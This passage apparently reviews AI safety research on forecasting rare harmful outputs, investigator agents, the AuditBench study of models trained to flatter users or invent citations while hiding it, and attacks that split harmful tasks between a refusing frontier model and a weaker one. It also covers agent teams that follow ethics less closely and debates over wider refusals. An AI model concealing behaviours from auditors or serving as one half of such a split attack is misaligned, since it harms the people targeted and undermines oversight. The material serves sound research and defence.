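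The main experiment used requests for dangerous information. The researchers took 100 to 1,000 test prompts and forecast the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, because some forecasts were far off. Most of the true probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

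Forecasts can also help auditors decide where to focus their effort. In another experiment, an auditor with a fixed budget could buy many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from a better one. Choosing by forecast gave the right model 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. Always picking the model that was more often the right choice would have been correct 54% of the time.

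The forecasts assume that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. The experiments were designed to make this true, but real users may find new uses for a model, and attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail. The largest forecasts also covered only about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, far fewer than a model receives in public use.

### Work on rare failures in 2026

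To save computation, the 2025 study mostly measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, although a model can express the same information in many ways. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, developed a cheaper way to estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They change a model's internal numbers to make an unsafe version of it, sample answers from that version, and correct for the difference:

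estimated risk = average of h(o) × p(o | x) / q(o | x)

A judge model sets h(o) to 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The original model gives the answer a probability of p, and the unsafe version gives it q. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a harmful answer, that answer counts for a thousandth. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and could estimate a risk of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Like ARCA, it requires access to the model's internals. Any mistakes the judge makes carry over into the estimate.

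Angell and colleagues also showed that tests with greedy decoding can miss many failures. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, with no attempt to get around the models' refusals. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording a request could also raise the risk. For one request to Phi-4, a Microsoft model, a paraphrase raised the estimated risk from about one in a million to 19%.

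A forecast can go wrong even when the test and later use draw on the same distribution. Suppose that one prompt in 100 million is unusually dangerous. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in later use would contain about a hundred. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the straight-line forecast is too low in such cases. Random noise usually pushes the forecast up, which fits the finding that most of the 2025 forecasts were not too low. But when they tested eleven models on real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecasts for all eleven underestimated the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word.

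Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its worst failures are easier to predict. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 when the model was trained only to keep the secret. On the toxic user prompts, a version that changed the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. They tested the method only on kinds of prompts included in the training, so it offers little protection against a kind that nobody has thought of.

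### Agents that investigate other models

Auditors increasingly use language models to do the searching. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), including Steinhardt, trained one model to write prompts that make another behave in a specified way. The trained investigator can write readable prompts for many targets, whereas ARCA has to start a new search for each one.

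The investigator first learns to guess prompts from outputs, using ordinary prompts and the target model's outputs. It then writes several prompts for each target output and learns to prefer those with a higher log p(o | x), the same quantity that ARCA adds to its objective. At this stage the investigator tended to settle on one strategy, such as asking the target model to repeat a phrase, so further rounds penalize the strategies it has already found.

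With 25 candidate prompts per target, the investigator got Llama 3.1 8B to support 85% of a list of common misconceptions. It also elicited 81% of a list of abnormal behaviours from a psychiatric manual. Li and colleagues used it to get around refusals as well. The initial training alone had reached 82% and 76%, so the later stages improved the variety of the prompts more than the success rate. Llama 3.1 8B also judged its own answers, and some of the successes are debatable. For example, one prompt was a first-person story about a vampire bite, and continuing the story counted as support for the belief that such bites turn people into vampires.

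An investigator can search for a behaviour that has been described to it, but an auditor often doesn't know what is wrong with a model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this harder problem. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and to avoid admitting it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about the behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

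The researchers compared 13 tool configurations. With only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, without the usual chat format. The tool didn't help when the agent had to write the openings itself. Tools that read or changed the target's internal numbers helped with some models but did worse overall than the best black-box tools. One meant to make the target more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%. No configuration included a token-by-token search like ARCA, so the comparison doesn't show whether one would help.

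On the models hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The hidden behaviours came from narrow extra training, which may make them easier to detect than problems that develop during a model's main training.

Sheshadri and colleagues found several reasons why useful tools did not always help. Agents often ignored them. In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain-text tool without a helper model, the agent never used it. Misleading results also led agents to investigate problems that did not exist. The "honesty" tool, for example, made models confess to faults they didn't have. And agents sometimes had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but agents that read them mistook the enthusiasm for a tendency to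 tell users what they wanted to hear.

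## How models that are safe alone can be misused together

ARCA, the investigator agents and the forecasts of rare behaviour all examine one model at a time, as do most of the tests that developers run before a release. In 2024, Jones and colleagues argued that even if every available model passed such tests, an attacker could still do harm by using more than one. In their study, a frontier model is a highly capable model trained to refuse harmful requests, and a weak model is a less capable one that refuses less. Many harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. The frontier model will do the difficult part because nothing in that part alone gives it a reason to refuse, and the weak model is capable enough to do the rest.

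This differs from a jailbreak, which better refusal training could in principle prevent. Here the frontier model behaves as its developer intended in every exchange, so even a perfectly aligned model could contribute to harm without producing a harmful output.

### The threat model

A threat model sets out what an attacker has, wants and can do. In this one the attacker has a set of models M and a test r for the result, where r(o) is 1 if the output o is the harmful output the attacker wants and 0 if it isn't. Before turn n, the attacker has a record of the models, prompts and outputs so far:

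τ = {(m₁, x₁, o₁), …, (mₙ₋₁, xₙ₋₁, oₙ₋₁)}

From this record the attacker chooses the next prompt and the model to send it to:

a(M, τ, r) = (xₙ, mₙ)

The model returns oₙ = mₙ(xₙ). The attacker wins if r(oₙ) = 1, and loses after N turns without success. If M contains a single model, or several copies of one, this is ordinary misuse of one model. The claim is that an attacker can fail with each model in M separately and still win with the whole set.

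The claim is only meaningful if the attacker's own abilities are limited. Someone who could write a harmful program unaided could get it from any model by asking the model to copy it out, and a second model would add nothing. Jones and colleagues describe two situations in which the attacker is naturally limited. One is automation, where an attacker wants a large number of harmful outputs and must choose one strategy in advance. The other is a task that no human could complete without the models. The experiments mostly concern automation, so they measure how many cases a fixed strategy solves, which may be far fewer than a skilled and patient person could solve with the same models.

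Any such strategy has to divide the task. In two of the four experiments, the researchers chose a single division that suited every case. In the other two, where a good division was harder to see, they had the weak model work out what harmless help would be useful, so no person needed to understand how to divide the task.

### What the pairs of models achieved

A pair of models might do better than either one alone simply because dividing a task makes it easier. The researchers therefore used two baselines. In the first, a single model received the whole task in one prompt. In the second, they divided the task as they did for the pair but gave every part to the same model. Any gain over the second baseline comes from using two different models.

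The largest experiment concerned vulnerable code, meaning programs that do a stated job but contain a deliberate security flaw. The test set had 300 cases, made up of 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. The frontier models were Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, in order of increasing capability. GPT-4 judged the programs, and an attempt succeeded only if the program did its job and had the flaw.

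| Weak model | Alone, asked once | Alone, task divided | With Haiku | With Sonnet | With Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 39.0% | 39.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 42.0% | 40.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 24.3% | 29.7% | 31.3% |

Sonnet and Opus scored zero on both baselines, and Haiku never got above 3.0%, because all three nearly always refused. Llama 2 70B gives the clearest result. Neither it nor Opus could do the task alone, and dividing the task added about one percentage point, but together they succeeded in 42.7% of cases. Llama 2 13B did worse than the smaller 7B version, probably because it refused more often.

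To generate explicit images, the researchers paired OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 with an older open model, Stable Diffusion v1.5. On three sets of 100 descriptions, the pair succeeded 14%, 30% and 54% of the time. The best results for either model alone were 4%, 2% and 12%. The researchers judged the images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had produced each one.

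The third experiment used 130 requests for malicious scripts of the kind used in hacking. Mixtral succeeded on 14 (10.8%) alone and 28 (21.5%) with Opus. Mistral 7B never exceeded 6.2% with any partner. The second baseline was necessary because dividing a task helped Haiku even without a partner. When Haiku handled every part itself, its success rate rose from 3.8% to 10.8% and its refusals fell from 85% to 55%. With only the first baseline, that improvement would have been attributed to its partner.

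In the last experiment, the models wrote posts meant to worsen a social media user's opinion of a politician. GPT-4 simulated the users based on their past posts. Opus alone scored zero. Mistral 7B alone scored 47.3% when asked once and 68.0% when the task was divided, and it scored 71.7% when combined with Opus. Most of that gain comes from dividing the task, and the last 3.7 points could be due to chance. When each post had to work on two users at once, the scores were 17.7%, 25.3% and 33.7%, so adding Opus made a bigger difference. The paper says the benefit of combining models grows from 5% to 33%, but these are relative gains over Mistral alone with the task divided.

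### How well the evidence supports the claim

Mistral 7B and Mixtral were not safe even alone. Each wrote working code with the requested flaw about a quarter of the time without a partner, so testing either model alone would have exposed the problem. The Mistral 7B results show that a frontier model can make an unsafe model considerably more useful to an attacker. Mixtral gained little. It did slightly worse with Haiku than alone, and its gain of 6 points with Opus is modest given standard errors of about 2.5 points on each score. The evidence that models that are safe alone can be misused together therefore comes mainly from Llama 2 70B and the image generators.

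Another weakness is that GPT-4 judged the outputs. Some of the researchers struggled to assess the programs without a model's help, and they considered expert review of all 12,000 outputs too expensive. The problems were also synthetic, since Claude 3 Opus wrote both the programming problems and the flaws.

Jones and colleagues reply that they never tuned their strategy to score well with GPT-4 as the judge, and that GPT-4 was not one of the models they tested. They expect an inaccurate judge to misjudge single models and pairs about equally, and they think a jump from 3% to 43% is too large for errors in judging to explain. The image experiment, which used human judges, gave the same pattern. Many success rates were also well above 0% and well below 100%, which suggests that the synthetic problems were reasonably varied.

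These replies are good reasons to believe that the pairs did better, but they give less support to the exact percentages. A judge might be more lenient with professional-looking code, and code that began with Claude probably looks more professional than code a weak model wrote from scratch. Only running the programs, or having specialists examine them, would show how many worked.

The researchers also did not try exhaustively to jailbreak the frontier models. They tried some mild techniques with limited success and suspected that stronger ones would get past the refusals on some tasks. An attacker in 2024 might therefore have done better with one jailbroken model than with two models used as intended. The researchers respond that they compared attackers of equal strength, and that combining models would still work if jailbreaks became difficult or impossible. This is a convincing warning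 about the future, but it leaves open how much combining models added to the danger in 2024.

They also predict that the problem will grow as both kinds of model improve. Four of the five weak models did best on vulnerable code when paired with Opus, the strongest partner, though the differences between partners were often small. A weak model that becomes good enough to do the whole task no longer needs a partner, so combinations matter most while the refusing models are much more capable than the willing ones.

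More recently, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) report in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that fine-tuning an open model on harmless-looking outputs from safeguarded frontier models helped it recover about 40% of a capability gap in a hazardous domain.

Groups of models can also behave badly without an attacker. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found on 12 consulting and software tasks that teams of cooperating agents met business goals better than a single agent but followed ethical guidelines less closely. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this gap on a medical task to diffusion of responsibility, in which agents check the whole system less often and leave problems to others. Appointing a safety lead and sharing a written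 safety specification closed the gap most reliably.

### Who should answer for a combination

If a model causes harm only when someone combines it with another, it is unclear which developer should be held responsible. One approach is to ask how much risk each model adds to what already exists. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) call this marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They developed the idea for open models, which anyone can download, and compared them with closed models and older technology such as web search.

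Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, identifies the defences that exist without them, looks for evidence that open models add risk, considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. The researchers found six of seven earlier studies of misuse incomplete by this standard. In their own preliminary analysis, they rated the added risk as low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities and considerable for fake intimate images of real people.

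The threat model's notation shows how combinations complicate this. If R(M) is the risk from a set of models M, then

marginal risk of m = R(M ∪ {m}) − R(M)

A test of m alone measures R({m}), which can be close to zero even when the marginal risk of releasing m is large. The success rate on vulnerable code is a rough stand-in for risk. Opus alone scores zero and Llama 2 70B alone scores 3.3%, but together they score 42.7%. Releasing Opus second therefore adds 39.4 percentage points, while releasing Llama 2 70B second adds 42.7. Almost all of the added risk is counted against whichever developer releases second, which is a poor way to assign blame for misuse that needs both models.

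The release of a new model can also change the risk from one that has been in use for months. Jones and colleagues therefore want developers to keep reassessing a model for as long as it is available. This would take a lot of work, because a developer would have to test its model with every other model that people might plausibly combine it with, and repeat the tests as new models came out.

Companies have often used marginal risk for a different purpose. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six companies' safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks allowed them to relax their safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model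 do little to prevent harm if an attacker can use another. OpenAI's conditions for relaxing its safeguards included making a public announcement and keeping them stronger than the competitor's.

For misuse, the argument works only if attackers know about the other model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely to hold, and cite the 2024 combination study. That study mostly paired a strong model that refused with a weaker one that didn't, so it only partly fits the brief's case of two equally capable models with weak safeguards. The test closest to that case paired Haiku with Mixtral on malicious scripts. Without the other, each model succeeded on 10.8% of the scripts at best, while Mixtral with Haiku's help succeeded on 17.7%. The difference is nine scripts and could be chance.

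The brief also draws an analogy with asbestos cases. Suppose a worker has worked in five mines, and exposure in any two would have caused the same disease. Each mine's operator can truthfully argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, yet some courts would hold all five liable. The same principle could apply to developers whose models jointly cause harm. But each mine operator did something wrong by itself, so a frontier developer whose model only supplied harmless code has a better defence.

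### What safety frameworks cover

Most frameworks still focus on a company's own models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as plans for how a developer will evaluate, monitor and control its most advanced systems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) considers them especially valuable where a model adds risk beyond that of existing tools, rather than just replacing equally effective ones. That test can include combinations, but only if evaluators count what people can do with the model and existing tools together, as well as what the model can do in place of those tools.

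The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) goes a little further. Its signatories accept that risk assessment should include other software that a model may be integrated into, where this is reasonably foreseeable. This wording fits the case of a company building a product from several models better than that of an attacker passing text between two separate services. It is debatable whether "integrated" covers the attacker.

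Anthropic changed its approach in 2026. The July version of its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), treats the risk "to the ecosystem as a whole" as what matters to society, and separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. For chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that use of their products will not make people significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This standard concerns what users go on to do, so unlike a standard based only on harmful outputs, it could cover a user who takes harmless answers to another model.

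One threshold in the policy compares a model's help with what would be available in a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Keeping the baseline fixed prevents a situation where each company adds a little risk to a total that keeps rising, which Williams and colleagues compare to slowly boiling a frog. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomed Anthropic's honesty about what one company can promise, but worried that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

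For open models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing each release with existing tools and closed models, and notes that most evaluations still don't do this systematically. It also recommends lighter measures for models well below the frontier. The 2024 results are a reason for caution about lighter measures, because Llama 2 70B was well below the frontier but still provided what an attacker with access to Opus lacked. The framework calls for new tests when a developer changes its own model or how it is released, but a combination can become dangerous when somebody else releases something. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the build-up of risk across many models as an unsolved problem.

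### Whether a model can refuse the harmless parts

A frontier developer could try to prevent combinations by refusing the harmless parts too, but this is difficult even with a single model, as Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) explain in *LLM Censorship*. A filter judges one text at a time, but a user can request the parts of something harmful in separate conversations, and each part may be acceptable. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that no filter can guarantee safety without severely restricting the model's usefulness. At the extreme, a developer could allow only approved prompts with approved answers, and the model would become a large lookup table.

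Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has a practical limit, because the user has to know how the parts fit together. Every harmful text consists of letters, for instance, but a user learns nothing new from a model that supplies the letters. Weak models loosen this limit. They can do an easy harmful part themselves, so not every part has to be harmless, and they can provide some of the knowledge needed to divide the task.

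Refusing would also hurt other users, because the frontier model's contribution to the vulnerable code was ordinary, secure code, which is what most programmers want from it. Jones and colleagues accept this and do not call for blanket refusal. They point out that even a model that was good only at explaining information could help an attacker, while the same skill helps developers fix faults and spot malicious activity. They want developers to weigh the benefits of a capability against all its risks, including those from combining models. The marginal risk framework is not enough to make that judgment because, as Kapoor and colleagues note, it does not include a way to weigh benefits against risks or to account for what is lost by withholding a model.

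Glukhov and colleagues would treat this as a computer security problem, controlling who has access and monitoring what users do. Monitoring is harder when an attacker uses two models. The frontier model's developer sees only harmless requests, and the harmful part may happen on the attacker's own computer, where the open model's developer cannot observe it. That developer also cannot recall the model once people have copied it.

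Wider refusals are easiest to justify where the possible harm is catastrophic and few people have a legitimate need for the help. Anthropic takes this approach in its policy on novel chemical and biological weapons, where it plans to extend its existing protections to more uses. Refusing to write secure code for a website is hard to justify, because millions of people need such code and an attacker whom one model refused could get it from many others.
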